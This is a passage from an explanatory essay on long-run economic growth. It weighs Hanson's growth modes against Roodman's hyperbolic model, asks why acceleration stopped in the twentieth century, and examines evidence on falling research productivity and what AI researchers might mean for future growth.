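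Three of the dates have already passed. Hanson restated the forecast in IEEE Spectrum's *Economics Of The Singularity*, where he calls the transition either overdue or due around 2075. There he expects growth to become 60 to 250 times as fast, so that an economy that now doubles in 15 years would double in a week to a month. (Those factors actually give three weeks to three months.)

Hanson checked his method by fitting it only to data up to 1900. The simple sum predicted that output would rise 35-fold by 2000, close to the 37-fold rise in his series. The flexible formula predicted only a 22-fold rise, because it put the industrial transition around 2060 instead of 2020. But it got industry's doubling time almost exactly right, so he concluded that the method is better at estimating speeds than dates.

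The farming era is a harsher test. By his fitted values, output doubled 8.9 times in the hunting era and 7.6 times in the farming era. Anyone who expected farming to last for as many doublings as hunting would have predicted the industrial transition for about the year 3200, twelve centuries late. At today's pace, an error of 1.3 doublings would be only about 20 years, but the industrial era has already had more doublings than either earlier era.

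### How different are the steps from a smooth curve?

Over the two million years of Hanson's record, output doubled about 26 times, while its doubling time fell from 230,000 years to 15, or halved about 14 times. The growth rate therefore doubled slightly more than once for every two doublings of output. That gives an average B of about 0.54 in the hyperbolic equation, almost the same as Roodman's 0.55. The match is partly luck, since the average depends on where the record starts and ends, but it suggests that Hanson's steps and Roodman's curve follow much the same long-run trend.

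People disagree about the shape of the trend even when they plot similar graphs. Hanson plots growth rates against output and sees something like a staircase. In *Was the industrial revolution a drastic departure from historic trends?* (2020), AI Impacts plots doubling times against output and finds the industrial revolution almost perfectly on trend, but calls this analysis very crude and doesn't offer a considered view.

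Roodman points out that output can also reach infinity in finite time through a series of ever faster modes. Suppose the next mode doubles output every two weeks and lasts for nine doublings, or 18 weeks. If each later mode is 150 times faster than the one before and also lasts for nine doublings, the second doubles output every couple of hours and is over within a day. Infinitely many such modes would fit into about four months. Hanson expects physical limits to prevent this, but he suggests in *The Labor-From-Factories Explosion* that the next mode might last only a year or so before something else changes.

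### Does the better fit settle it?

Hanson's flexible formula has an average error of 1.7%, compared with 10% for the best hyperbolic curve, which reaches infinity in 2004. But Hanson's formula has eight adjustable parameters, compared with three for the hyperbolic curve. Christiano argues that a model with more parameters will fit better, and that any particular set of values for them has a lower prior probability.

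With 54 data points, five extra parameters alone probably can't explain such a large difference. More seriously, Hanson tested a hyperbolic curve without the lasting shocks in Roodman's model, so that curve's poor fit isn't strong evidence against continuous acceleration. Christiano found that separate curves fitted simulated histories well even though growth in those histories accelerated continuously but randomly, with no separate eras.

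Roodman criticizes the debate more generally, arguing that if nobody specifies how the errors should behave, any shape can count as a fit, because the error term absorbs any mismatch with the data.

Christiano's best evidence comes from the period after 1500, when the data are better. The growth rate rose over several centuries, which is consistent with continuous acceleration but a very poor fit for three plain exponentials. Hanson needs an unexplained 58-year curve, which supports this. Garfinkel replies that a transition spreading unevenly around the world need not look like a sum of exponentials. He also thinks the arrival of American crops such as maize and potatoes gave population a one-time boost that obscures the underlying trend.

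Evidence from prehistory hasn't shown which theory is right either. In *Testing My Growth Model*, Hanson predicts that growth accelerated smoothly from about 100,000 to 5,000 years ago, with no separate revolution in human behavior 50,000 years ago. He cites archaeological finds suggesting that complex tools and settled villages had early origins. But continuous acceleration also predicts gradual change, so these finds don't favor his model over Roodman's.

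People who look for jumps in more recent data find different ones. *When Did Growth Begin?* (2025) estimates that English productivity didn't grow between 1250 and 1590, then grew by about 2% a decade from 1600 to 1800 and 5% a decade from 1810 to 1860. This looks like two steps, the first well before the industrial revolution. However, the estimates are compatible with the very slow early growth in Kremer's population data.

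In *Additive Growth*, Philippon (2023) argues that productivity rises by a roughly constant amount each year, not a constant percentage, and that this amount jumped around 1650, 1830 and 1930. In *Is Growth Additive?*, Jones, López-Salido and Philippon (2026) also find that constant additions describe the data better than exponential growth. If productivity works this way, its percentage growth falls between jumps. Christiano would say that growth with enough jumps starts to look continuous.

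### The case for a single change

Of the alternatives to hyperbolic growth, Garfinkel finds it most likely that growth in each era before the industrial revolution was irregular, with a rough limit on its speed, rather than neatly exponential. In a comment on his post *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, he explains why he thinks the industrial revolution removed such a limit.

The economic historian Joel Mokyr argues that earlier inventions, such as the water mill and the printing press, each transformed an industry but that progress then slowed, whereas after about 1760 inventions kept leading to further inventions. Robert Allen, another economic historian, explains why this began in Britain. Expanding trade had raised British wages, and coal was cheap, so machines that used fuel to save labor were profitable there when they wouldn't have been elsewhere. The machines raised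 productivity and wages further, which made it worthwhile to invent more of them.

The theory that more people produce faster growth doesn't easily explain why the industrial revolution began in Britain. China had perhaps 30 times as many people and similarly advanced technology, but historians typically think it made negligible technical progress during the industrial revolution. By estimates Garfinkel cites, income per person in China was already about as high in 1000 as it was in England in 1700.

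Christiano attributes the Industrial Revolution's start in Europe rather than China to chance. In models like Roodman's, random events can shift the date of an industrial revolution by around 500 years, so a gap of a few centuries between Europe and China needs no special explanation. He also thought China might have industrialized soon after Europe, because its population more than doubled in the eighteenth century. Garfinkel replied that much of that increase came from new American crops, which grew on land unsuited to rice or wheat. In one set of estimates, Chinese industry shrank by half between 1600 and 1840, and income per person fell by about a quarter. Christiano accepted that the population surge was probably temporary, but still thought China would have had a good chance of growing rapidly within another 500 years.

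Chance is a reasonable explanation for the mismatch in timing, but it makes the theory of continuous acceleration hard to test. If the predicted timing can be off by 500 years, almost nothing that happened in Britain or China could count against the theory.

Garfinkel also argues that countries of broadly similar size can grow at very different rates. South Korea's economy may have grown about ten times as fast as North Korea's for much of its history. Bad institutions can evidently hold growth far below what a country's population would allow, and perhaps some barrier held back every country before the industrial revolution. But South Korea was mostly adopting existing technology, which weakens the comparison. It shows that institutions can block catch-up growth, but not that they set the pace of invention for the world.

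Roodman adds that economists usually count institutions and culture as part of technology, since they affect how much a society gets out of its resources. A larger world, with more societies, could try more arrangements and copy the successful ones. Garfinkel doubts that institutions accumulate in the way ideas do. He also points out that if inventions get harder as technology advances, Kremer's theory has the strange implication that eight billion hunter-gatherers in 10,000 BCE would have innovated faster than we do, although he admits that this stretches the theory unfairly.

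The argument about energy is more concrete. Before fossil fuels, most energy for work came from plants, which people ate, fed to animals or burned. Windmills and waterwheels helped, but nobody could store their energy or send it elsewhere. That put a soft limit on how much energy each person could use, and coal removed it. Coal can help explain why growth kept rising, but it can't explain why growth began to rise, because growth had already risen between 1500 and 1800, and Garfinkel agrees that coal mattered little until the nineteenth century.

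He also lists many other differences between the two eras, in education, finance, law, attitudes to commerce and organized research. Christiano thinks a long list makes a jump less likely. If seven things affect growth and each changes on its own schedule, growth should rise gradually, so anyone who argues for a jump has to explain why they changed together. Allen's account partly explains this, since high wages, machines and education encouraged one another.

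There is also no good theory of repeated jumps. Roodman says that Hanson's model, taken literally, implies that the beginnings of every economic revolution were present two million years ago. If we run the simple sum of growth modes backward, the industrial economy of 1903 shrinks to what would support one person by about 1450. Hanson suggests that a new mode may need an economy of a certain size or density, but he doesn't know the threshold for the next one. Economists do have models of a single transition, such as those in which industry overtakes farming once technology is good enough. These models make one jump plausible but give no reason to expect another.

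### Testing B = 1 and testing B above zero

Garfinkel and Roodman disagreed partly about which hypothesis to test. Garfinkel's main hypothesis was that the growth rate is proportional to the size of the economy, which means B = 1. Roodman objected that any B above zero is enough for a singularity. If output rises tenfold, the growth rate rises tenfold with B = 1, about 3.5-fold with B = 0.55 and twofold with B = 0.3. Garfinkel's estimates from population data up to 1700 rule out B = 1 but not a slower acceleration. He agreed that B above zero is the more important hypothesis and that his post had mixed up the two.

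But a B above zero across the whole record doesn't show that growth was hyperbolic. Suppose an economy grows at 0.05% a year until output has risen 100-fold, then at 2% a year until output has risen another 100-fold. Growth is exponential within each era, but fitting the hyperbolic equation to one growth rate per doubling of output still gives a B of about 0.6. With growth at 2%, the formula 1/(B · g) then predicts a singularity in about 83 years, even though the growth rate is constant.

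The fitted curve in this example overestimates growth before the jump, underestimates it just after, and overestimates it again at the end, giving about 5% instead of 2%. Roodman's model makes the same errors in the same order on the historical record. A single jump would explain these errors, but so would a long acceleration that stopped in the twentieth century.

This is why Garfinkel cares most about the data from before the industrial revolution, where the explanations differ. Roodman wants to extrapolate the trend, so he has no reason to leave out later data.

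### What difference does it make?

If growth accelerates continuously, the chance of a further acceleration depends on how much the economy grows. Christiano thinks each doubling of output brings a significant chance of one, though he lowers his estimate because growth has stagnated for decades.

Garfinkel thinks that if growth has jumped twice, with farming and with industry, the chance of at least one more jump is above 50%. This tells us very little about when the next jump would happen. The table shows the chance of a jump between now and 2100 if jumps keep coming at their past average rate, measured either per year or per doubling of output. It assumes that the economy grows 3% a year until then.

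| Record used | Two jumps, rate per year | Two jumps, rate per doubling |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2 million BCE | 0.007% | 22% |
| Since 10,000 BCE | 1.2% | 34% |

Counting by doublings is more reasonable if growth itself creates the conditions for a jump, as it does in Hanson's account. But two jumps are too few to show that this is the right way to count, or that jumps come at a steady rate at all. In *A note on historical economic growth*, Karnofsky regards Hanson's extrapolation as a reasonable best guess, though he acknowledges there is no strong reason for growth modes to follow a pattern. He thinks that a good forecast based on modes would still show a good chance of explosive growth this century, but that the overall case would be somewhat weaker.

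If the industrial revolution was the only jump in growth, there is no interval between jumps to measure. Growth might speed up again for some new reason, or slow down as the most important inventions run out. Roodman himself gives significant weight to the possibility that growth will never accelerate again.

Christiano concludes "maybe, maybe not" from the historical record. He thinks this uncertainty is enough to reject a strong assumption that the future will resemble the recent past, and he looks to current technology for evidence about what will happen.

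## Why did growth stop accelerating?

Roodman's curve and Hanson's preferred model both imply faster growth than the world economy has today. Growth stopped accelerating in the twentieth century, though the date depends on the measure. Output per person in the richest countries has grown by roughly 2% a year since about 1900. Growth in total world output kept rising until about 1960, reached around 5% a year, and then fell.

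### Two breaks, sixty years apart

Economists call a country a frontier economy if its technology and income are near the highest in the world, and they usually use the United States to represent the frontier. The table shows average annual growth in the United States and worldwide.

| Period | US output per person | World population | World output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1820–1870 | 1.3% | 0.4% | 0.9% |
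| 1870–1913 | 1.8% | 0.8% | 2.1% |
| 1913–1950 | 1.6% | 0.9% | 1.8% |
| 1950–1960 | 1.7% | 1.9% | 4.7% |
| 1960–1970 | 2.9% | 2.0% | 5.0% |
| 1970–1980 | 2.1% | 1.9% | 3.8% |
| 1980–2000 | 2.2% | 1.6% | 3.1% |
| 2000–2019 | 1.2% | 1.2% | 3.7% |
| 2026 (forecast) | 2.3% (total output) | 0.8% | 3.1% |

The output figures up to 2000 come from Maddison's estimates. For 2000–2019, the US figure comes from official statistics and the world figure from Roodman's series. The 2026 forecasts come from the International Monetary Fund (IMF), which also estimates that the world economy grew 3.5% in 2025 (Hou, 2026, *IMF：全球经济增速较去年下调至3.1%，通胀风险重燃*).

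The World Bank's *Navigating a Cloudy Outlook* forecasts world growth of 2.5% in 2026, which is lower than the IMF's main figure. They differ largely because the World Bank converts each country's output at market exchange rates, while the IMF adjusts for lower prices in poorer countries, which gives more weight to fast-growing economies such as India. The IMF's *World Economic Outlook* (2026) has a separate table at market exchange rates. Maddison and Roodman also adjust for price differences, so the IMF's main figure is the better one to compare with theirs.

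World output growth is roughly population growth plus growth in output per person. Subtracting the population column from the last column therefore gives growth in output per person, which was 1.3% a year in 1870–1913 and 3.0% a year in the 1960s. World output growth rose by 2.9 percentage points between those periods, with 1.2 points coming from faster population growth and 1.7 from faster growth in output per person.

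Much of the 1.7 points was catch-up growth, which poorer countries get by adopting technology already used elsewhere. Before 1913, output per person grew more slowly in the world as a whole than in the United States, so most countries were falling further behind. In the 1950s, output per person grew by 2.8% a year worldwide but only 1.7% in the United States. Between 1950 and 1973, it grew by about 4% a year in Western Europe and 8% in Japan, as both rebuilt after the war and adopted American methods.

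Total world output kept accelerating after growth at the frontier had become steady, because there were more people each year and many of them lived in countries that were catching up. Population growth then slowed, and Europe and Japan had less left to copy. China and India have since done much of the catching up, which kept world growth at 3.7% a year in 2000–2019 even though US output per person grew by only 1.2% a year.

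### Which series should we extrapolate?

A country at the technological frontier can't copy better technology from anyone else, so its growth shows roughly what new technology yields. Other countries can also grow by copying, but only until they catch up. Davidson's report for Open Philanthropy therefore argues that world output can't accelerate for long unless the frontier accelerates too. Data for frontier countries are also much better than the estimates for most of the world.

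The frontier series also departs further from the old trend than the world series does. World output has risen about 5.4-fold since growth stopped rising around 1970. With Roodman's B of 0.55, that should have made growth about 2.5 times as fast. Frontier growth has been steady for about 120 years. Davidson estimates that frontier output rose 10- to 15-fold in that time, which should have made growth roughly four times as fast. Maddison's figures for the United States alone show a 30-fold rise in output between 1900 and 2008, enough to make growth more than six times as fast on the old trend. Instead, annual growth in total US output fell from 3.9% in 1870–1913 to 2.0% in 2000–2019.

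Roodman found a similar mismatch when he fitted his model to French output per person. Every figure after 1870 was below the model's median prediction, and most were between the 20th and 35th percentiles. His equation also assumes that people always reinvest the same share of output. Rich countries have spent a rising share on research, so their growth should have accelerated even more than the equation predicts.

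The best argument for using the world total is that ideas cross borders. American growth depends on research in Germany and Japan, which a model of the United States alone leaves out. Kremer's and Roodman's theories are about everyone who shares ideas, so strictly speaking they make no prediction about a single country.

The country at the economic frontier also changes over time. Britain was richer than the United States for most of the nineteenth century, so some early American growth was catch-up growth. Anyone who uses the US series for the whole period is choosing a country because they know it later took the lead.

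The frontier series also accelerates over several centuries. Davidson found clear acceleration in graphs for the United States, England and France when the data started in 1700 or 1800, but very little sign of it after 1900. The date when acceleration stopped varies between countries and measures. For example, total English output has grown close to exponentially since 1800, although it grew faster after the First World War than before it.

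Someone who trusts the long trend might reply that frontier technology advances in spurts and catch-up growth fills the gaps between them. But it would be a strange coincidence if the two always added up to a smooth curve for the world economy. And if spurts are hard to predict, the next one might be a long way off.

The frontier series is the better guide to whether growth is accelerating now, because world growth rose between 1900 and 1960 mainly through population growth and poorer countries catching up. Population growth is already slowing, and catching up must eventually end. The longer series is still useful for explaining why growth accelerated before 1900, which might also help explain why the acceleration stopped.

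### When more output stopped producing more people

The ideas feedback loop depended on extra output leading to extra people. From about 1880, extra output stopped having this effect in the richer countries. Incomes rose, but people had fewer children. Demographers call this fall in birth rates the demographic transition. New ideas still raised output, but the extra output now made people richer and better educated instead of increasing the population.

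Economists have built models of very long-run growth in which population growth first rises and then falls as people get richer. In one that Charles Jones published in 2001, very poor people can barely keep their numbers steady. As incomes rise, fewer people die young, and parents can feed a family with less work, which leaves more time for children. As wages rise further, time spent on children costs more in lost pay, so people choose to have fewer. Economic growth accelerates while population growth is rising and settles down after population growth falls.

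Oded Galor and David Weil's 2000 model relies on education instead. Faster technological progress makes schooling more valuable, so parents have fewer children and educate them better. The extra education speeds up innovation for a while, but smaller families eventually slow it down. If innovation becomes too slow, schooling becomes less valuable and families get larger again, so growth returns to a steady rate. Davidson isn't convinced by this version, because the United Nations expects birth rates to keep falling.

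World population growth didn't peak until the 1960s, which is an obvious objection to dating the change to 1880. But the loop works only if extra output makes population grow faster, and that was no longer happening in the countries that did most of the world's research. In the United States, for example, population growth fell from 2.1% a year in 1870–1913 to 0.8% in 2000–2019. Much of the later increase in world population growth came from falling death rates in poorer countries, where few people worked on new technology.

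This account explains both breaks fairly well. Birth rates fell first in the rich countries, where growth per person leveled off around 1900. They fell in most other countries after about 1960, which lowered the growth of the world total. But the dates match only roughly, since birth rates in France and the United States were already falling in the early nineteenth century, when growth in both countries was still speeding up.

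### Why growth became steady

The demographic transition explains why growth stopped accelerating, but not why it then stayed close to 2%. The usual explanation for that is a semi-endogenous growth model, in which ideas get harder to find and steady growth requires the number of researchers to keep rising. Jones developed the best-known version in 1995.

The model uses the research equation from the discussion of Kremer, with research effort R in place of population. To keep it simple, assume that twice as many researchers produce twice as much at any given level of technology:

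dA/dt = a · R · A^c

Dividing by A gives the growth rate of technology, g:

g = a · R / A^d, where d = 1 − c

The number d measures how strongly returns to research diminish. If d = 2, for example, the same research effort produces a quarter as much percentage growth once technology has doubled.

For g to stay constant, R must grow exactly as fast as A^d. If A grows at the rate g, then A^d grows at the rate d · g. Writing r for the growth rate of research effort, we need r = d · g, so

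g = r / d

If output per person grows at the same rate as technology, its growth rate also equals the growth rate of research effort divided by d, the strength of diminishing returns. If research effort grows 4% a year and d is 2, output per person grows 2% a year.

The economy moves toward this rate, r/d, by itself. The growth rate g changes at the proportional rate r − d · g. If g is below r/d, research effort is growing faster than problems are getting harder, so g rises. If g is above r/d, it falls.

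In this model, doubling the number of researchers raises growth only for a while, and a permanent increase requires the number to grow faster. This explains how the world's population could grow about sixfold after 1880 without frontier growth becoming six times as fast. Kremer showed that the same equation also fits the earlier period of accelerating growth, when extra output produced extra people and the number of researchers grew faster as the economy grew.

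The model's main attraction is that it doesn't depend on a coincidence. Some other theories get steady growth from a constant number of researchers, but only if d is exactly zero. If d is slightly above zero, growth fades away, and if it is slightly below, output becomes infinite. Past discoveries help researchers but also use up the easy ideas, and nothing makes these two effects cancel exactly, as d = 0 requires. Solow criticized a similar theory for relying on such a coincidence.

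The economist Jakub Growiec proved in 2007 that a wide class of growth models produces steady exponential growth only if some condition holds exactly. In Jones's model, the number of researchers must grow at a steady rate, which is roughly what happened in the twentieth century.

Davidson gives semi-endogenous models about a 75% chance of being the right explanation for recent growth. He also considers a 2020 model by Pietro Peretto in which more research would make growth explode, but new firms keep growth steady by spreading the research more thinly. The model implies that the number of firms must grow faster than the population and that a law against starting new firms would send output to infinity. Davidson finds both implications hard to believe.

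### Why growth should now slow down

The same formula predicts slower growth once research effort grows more slowly. The number of researchers can rise because the population grows or because a larger share of people do research. The United Nations expects world population to peak in the 2080s, and the share can't go above 100%.

Suppose d is 2 and the growth of research effort falls suddenly from 4% to 1% a year. Growth in output per person then falls from 2% to 1.2% after 25 years, 0.9% after 50 and 0.7% after a century, and eventually approaches 0.5%. If research effort instead stops growing, growth in output per person falls to 1% after 25 years and 0.5% after 75. Technology keeps improving, but its next doubling takes 75 years instead of 35.

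Jones draws the same conclusion from his model. Davidson also cites Peter Kruse-Andersen, who used a model of this type in 2017 to project that output per person would grow by an average of 0.45% a year until 2100, even without allowing for slower population growth.

*From Balanced Growth to Innovation Cycles* (2026) also finds that faster population growth raises long-run productivity growth, by an amount that depends partly on how the economy divides its resources between research and production. It also describes a case in which technological progress makes up for a shrinking population. Slower population growth therefore makes slower economic growth likely but not certain.

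### Was the singularity canceled in 1960?

In 2019 the blogger Scott Alexander wrote a popular essay arguing that the singularity had been canceled in 1960. His main graph plots the world economy's doubling time against the number of years before 2020, with both axes on logarithmic scales. Until around 1960, the points fall close to a straight line that heads toward a doubling time of zero in the early twenty-first century. After that, doubling times stop getting shorter.

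Alexander's explanation was population. For most of history, more money meant more people, some of whom invented things. Industrial societies instead spent the money on machines, which could do the work of many people but couldn't invent anything. They could send more people to college, but that has less effect than ever-faster population growth. He thought AI might one day turn money into researchers again.

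He also argues that total output stayed on trend through the industrial revolution. In his view, output had begun to grow faster than people can reproduce, so some of the growth raised incomes instead of population. If so, the loop was already weakening before birth rates fell. Even if they had never fallen, the limit on how many children people can have would eventually have stopped the acceleration. Jones's 2001 model has such a limit too, because each child takes up a fixed amount of a parent's time.

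The graph makes the trend look more precise than it was. Counting years back from 2020 builds in the assumption that the trend leads to a date in the early twenty-first century. It also spreads out the most recent decades, which exaggerates the break. Counting back from 2050 or 2100 instead bunches the latest points together, and a straight line passes close to them. Plotting doubling times against the size of the economy avoids choosing a date and still shows the slowdown.

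Alexander also suggests that an ancient Egyptian economist with modern methods would have predicted a singularity in about the same century. This is hard to reconcile with Yakovenko's fit to population data from before 1700, which reaches infinity in 3130.

World economic growth stopped accelerating around 1960, but growth in the countries at the technological frontier stopped accelerating earlier. Alexander recognizes this and puts the end of the British trend at around 1900. If new technology comes mostly from frontier countries, acceleration had lost its main source well before 1960, and population growth and catch-up by poorer countries hid the change for another two generations.

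### Other explanations

**Steeper diminishing returns.** Perhaps inventions became so much harder to find in the twentieth century that growth would have stopped accelerating anyway. Jones estimated from ten thousand years of data that c was about 0.5, while later work on American research puts it near −2. Davidson thinks the demographic transition matters more than this change. Growth is steady for any c below 1 if the number of researchers grows at a fixed rate, but it can still accelerate with c at −2 if population rises with output.

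That second claim depends on land's share of output. In Kremer's model, where that share is a third, growth stops accelerating at exactly c = −2. If the share is a tenth, growth still accelerates strongly at the same c, with B at about 0.7. Davidson's argument is therefore convincing for a modern economy, in which land matters little, but less so for a farming economy.

**One-off gains.** Frontier growth also came partly from changes that can't continue forever. John Fernald and Charles Jones estimated in 2014 that the rising share of people doing research accounted for 58% of growth in US output per person since 1950, and better education for another 20%. The remaining 22% of a 2% growth rate is about 0.4% a year, close to Kruse-Andersen's projection. Chang-Tai Hsieh and colleagues attribute more than 20% of the rise in incomes since 1950 to better use of talent, as women and people of color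 entered jobs that had been closed to them. This share overlaps with the other estimates, so they can't be added up.

These gains made growth faster, so they don't explain why it stopped accelerating. But they help explain why growth per person stayed near 2% while population growth in rich countries was slowing. They also suggest that the steady growth of the last century may have been a temporary stage between acceleration and decline. US growth per person of 1.2% a year in 2000–2019 fits this view, although that period includes the 2008 financial crisis and is too short to be conclusive.

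One possible explanation is that official statistics understate growth because new goods such as smartphones are hard to value. But this would restore the acceleration only if the error kept growing. For true growth to have matched Roodman's curve in 2019, about half of it would have to be missing from the statistics. A lot of growth also went unmeasured in the nineteenth century, when railways, anesthetics and electric light were new. DeLong spreads his adjustment for new goods evenly over two centuries, so it raises the growth rate without making it accelerate.

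The slowdown may be temporary, since world growth has stalled before and then recovered. Growth was slower from 200 BCE to 1000 CE than in the thousand years before, and output didn't grow at all between 1200 and 1400. These pauses lasted far longer than the current one, but the economy grew only 1.7-fold during the first, compared with 5.4-fold since 1970. In a theory where growth depends on the size of the economy, a pause is measured by how much the economy grows during it, so the current pause is the largest.

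The slowdown would also be unlikely to happen by chance. The last four results in Roodman's test of his model, for 1990 to 2019, all fell between the 20th and 30th percentiles of the model's predictions. If the model were right, the chance of four in a row below the 30th would be about 1 in 120. Davidson considers this only a moderate reason to distrust the model, because a single lasting cause could have lowered all four results.

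Growth has not picked up since 2019. *World Bank warns the 2020s are becoming a ‘lost decade’* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that the world economy is on course for its slowest decade since the 1960s. The World Bank blames a series of shocks, including the pandemic, wars and high interest rates, so some of the weakness may pass. Under optimistic assumptions about AI, the World Bank thinks growth in the 2030s could exceed its average in the 2000s. To return to Roodman's curve, however, growth would have to triple to about 9% a year right away and then keep rising.

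## Does falling research productivity rule out renewed acceleration?

Jones's model predicts that growth will slow once research effort stops rising, and how much it slows depends on how strongly returns to research diminish. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) measured these diminishing returns by comparing how fast technologies improved with how many people were working on them. In almost every area it examined, the same number of researchers achieved less growth than before.

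### How much has research productivity fallen?

They define research productivity as the growth rate of a technology divided by the effective number of researchers. For the whole US economy, they measure technology by total factor productivity (TFP), the output produced from a given amount of labor and capital. The effective number of researchers is research spending divided by the wage of a highly educated worker, which is roughly the number of such workers the money could hire.

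Since the 1930s, the effective number of researchers in the United States has risen 23-fold, while TFP growth has fallen somewhat. Research productivity has therefore fallen about 41-fold, or 5.1% a year. At that rate, research effort has to double every 14 years to keep growth constant.

To compare technologies, Bloom and colleagues assume that research productivity is proportional to 1/A^β, where A is the level of the technology and β (d in the semi-endogenous model) is the strength of diminishing returns. β is then the rate at which research productivity falls divided by the rate at which the technology improves. For the US economy, research productivity fell by 5.1% a year while TFP grew by about 1.65%, so β is 5.1/1.65, or 3.1.

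| Technology | Change in research productivity per year | β |
|---|---|---|
| US economy (TFP) | −5.1% | 3.1 |
| Density of computer chips | −6.8% | 0.2 |
| Corn yields, seed research only | −9.9% | 7.2 |
| Corn yields, including crop protection | −6.2% | 4.5 |
| Cotton yields, seed research only | −3.4% | 2.5 |
| Cotton yields, including crop protection | +1.3% | −0.9 |
| New drugs approved | −3.5% | – |
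| Years of life saved from heart disease, per publication | −3.7% | – |
| Sales of publicly traded firms | −11.1% | 1.1 |

Computer chips are the best-known example. Moore's law is the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. Maintaining that pace now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. But chips have one of the lowest values of β in the table. Density grew by about 35% a year, so each doubling needed only slightly more research than the last. Research productivity fell quickly because the industry went through so many doublings.

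Bloom and colleagues define research productivity in terms of percentage growth, a choice some economists dispute. A chapter published by the OECD uses American corn to explain the disagreement. Between 1980 and 2008, research effort stayed roughly constant and yields rose by about 1.5 bushels per acre every year. Yields started at about 100 bushels and ended near 150, so the growth rate fell from 1.5% to 1.0%. By Bloom and colleagues' definition, research productivity fell by a third, although researchers were still adding the same number of bushels each year. The percentage definition is the right one for judging whether growth can accelerate, because acceleration means a rising percentage growth rate.

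### Are ideas really getting harder to find?

Boeing and Hünermund (2020), in *A Global Decline in Research Productivity?*, found a similar decline among firms in China and Germany, so the decline isn't limited to the United States. More recent disputes are mostly about its cause.

Ekerdt and Wu (2024), in *Self-Selection and the Diminishing Returns of Research*, attribute part of the fall in research productivity to a decline in researchers' average ability, which they estimate at 49% between 1960 and 2017. The share of American workers doing research has tripled since the 1960s, largely because many more people went to college. If the most able people were already in research, the newcomers would lower the average.

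They infer ability from pay. People who leave research for other work earn less than the researchers who stay, which suggests that people on the margin of becoming researchers are less able than the average researcher. Pay also became more unequal among researchers and other graduates as colleges expanded, as one would expect if colleges were admitting a wider range of people. This second finding is weaker evidence, since pay could have become more unequal for reasons unrelated to ability.

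This decline in ability should end when the share of people doing research stops rising, so it shouldn't count toward β, which describes a permanent feature of research. Removing it makes predicted long-run growth 1.85 times as high. In Jones's 1995 model, this raises growth in income per person from about 0.6% to 1.1% a year. Because predicted growth is inversely proportional to β, the same correction would lower Bloom and colleagues' estimate of β from 3.1 to about 1.7.

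Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues (2026), in *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas*, raise a more basic objection. Bloom and colleagues compare research with growth without observing ideas directly. If growth is slow, they conclude that ideas have become harder to find, but ideas might be plentiful and something else might be holding growth back. Fort and colleagues instead measure ideas using patents, which they linked to US Census Bureau records of private firms from 1977 to 2021. They examined separately how much research adds to ideas and how much ideas add to growth.

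For the first step, from research to ideas, they found that patents per inflation-adjusted research dollar rose. This ratio fell among publicly traded firms, the group Bloom and colleagues had studied, but those firms' share of American patents shrank from 63% to 55%. A firm that spent 1% more on research got about 0.26% more patents in the late 1970s and 0.48% more by the mid-2010s.

The link between ideas and growth also persisted. When a firm's stock of patents grew 10 percentage points faster over five years, its sales per worker grew 1.2 points faster in 1977–1982 and 3.7 points faster in 2012–2017. But other influences on growth got worse. Between 2007 and 2012, firms' patent growth predicted a 2% rise in sales, but sales fell by about 6%. The financial crisis explains some of that, though Fort and colleagues also suspect that firms now benefit less from one another's ideas. Asterisk's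 *Ideas Aren't Getting Harder to Find* suggests that ideas may just have become harder to sell.

These results are correlations, and many ideas never become patents. Fort and colleagues acknowledge that unpatented ideas could matter more for growth than patented ones and could be getting scarcer. Changes in patent law and in firms' reasons for patenting could also raise the number of patents even if the number of ideas stayed the same, though this should weaken the link between patents and growth.

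Even taken at face value, the results don't show that β is zero. Patents per research dollar correspond to new ideas per researcher, not to percentage growth in the stock of ideas. If each researcher keeps producing the same number of ideas, the stock grows by a shrinking percentage and β is 1. Rising patents per dollar therefore suggest that β is below 1, which is still far below 3.1.

A β that low makes past growth harder to explain. If effort grew by more than 4% a year for most of a century and β were below 1, TFP growth should have climbed above 4% a year. It never did, so some other obstacle must have held it down.

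This affects what we should expect from AI that can do research. *AI and the Real Bottlenecks to Growth*, published by the Economic Innovation Group, where Goldschlag works, points out that if Bloom and colleagues are right, faster growth requires only more researchers, which AI might supply. If Fort and colleagues are right, AI researchers could produce many ideas that add little to output until the other obstacle is removed.

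### The pessimist's argument

The semi-endogenous model predicts slower growth. The pessimist extends this prediction, arguing that if each advance needs more researchers than the last and population stops growing, progress slows toward a halt.

If research effort is constant and technology now grows at the rate g, its level after t years is

A(t) = A₀ · (1 + β · g · t)^(1/β)

Suppose g is 1% a year and β is 3.1. With a constant number of researchers, technology takes about 244 years to double, compared with 70 if growth stayed at 1%, and the next doubling takes about 2,100 years. If the number of researchers instead shrinks by 0.5% a year, technology never doubles and approaches a ceiling of about 1.9 times its present level.

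In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad uses similar evidence to question whether AI could improve itself ever faster. In a summary of the paper, Riley Harris lists the 18-fold rise in chip research among Thorstad's reasons for doubt. One commenter on the summary objects that standard growth models, even with strong diminishing returns, still predict hyperbolic growth if AI can replace workers and people can use output to make more AI. Another replies that Thorstad never treated diminishing returns as decisive.

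The objection is correct about the models. The pessimist shows that growth fades if research effort stops rising, but effort might keep rising if output could once again buy more of it. *Where I have landed on “ideas getting harder to find”* makes a similar point about history. It accepts that ideas get harder to find, but notes that growth has accelerated over the long run, so people's ability to find ideas must usually have improved faster than ideas became harder to find.

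### When does growth accelerate anyway?

Diminishing returns determine how much extra research each advance requires. We also need to know how much extra research each advance makes possible. Let X stand for the inputs that grow with output, F for the inputs that don't, and θ for the share of output that F earns. Then

Y = A · X^(1−θ) · F^θ

In Kremer's farming economy, for example, X is people, F is land and θ is a third.

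Suppose people reinvest a fixed share of output in X, so that X rises in proportion to Y. Since F doesn't change, the equation becomes

Y ∝ A · Y^(1−θ)

where ∝ means "is proportional to". Dividing both sides by Y^(1−θ) gives Y^θ ∝ A, and so

Y ∝ A^(1/θ)

A 1% advance in technology therefore raises output by about 1/θ percent in the long run. If θ is a third, output rises by 3%, as in Kremer's model.

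Now suppose that research effort R is also a fixed share of output. Technology grows at the rate

g = a · R^λ / A^β

where λ, the exponent called b in the discussion of Kremer, is the percentage by which idea growth rises when research effort rises by 1%. Replacing R with A^(1/θ) gives

g ∝ A^(λ/θ − β)

The growth rate rises as technology improves if the exponent is positive, which means

λ/θ > β

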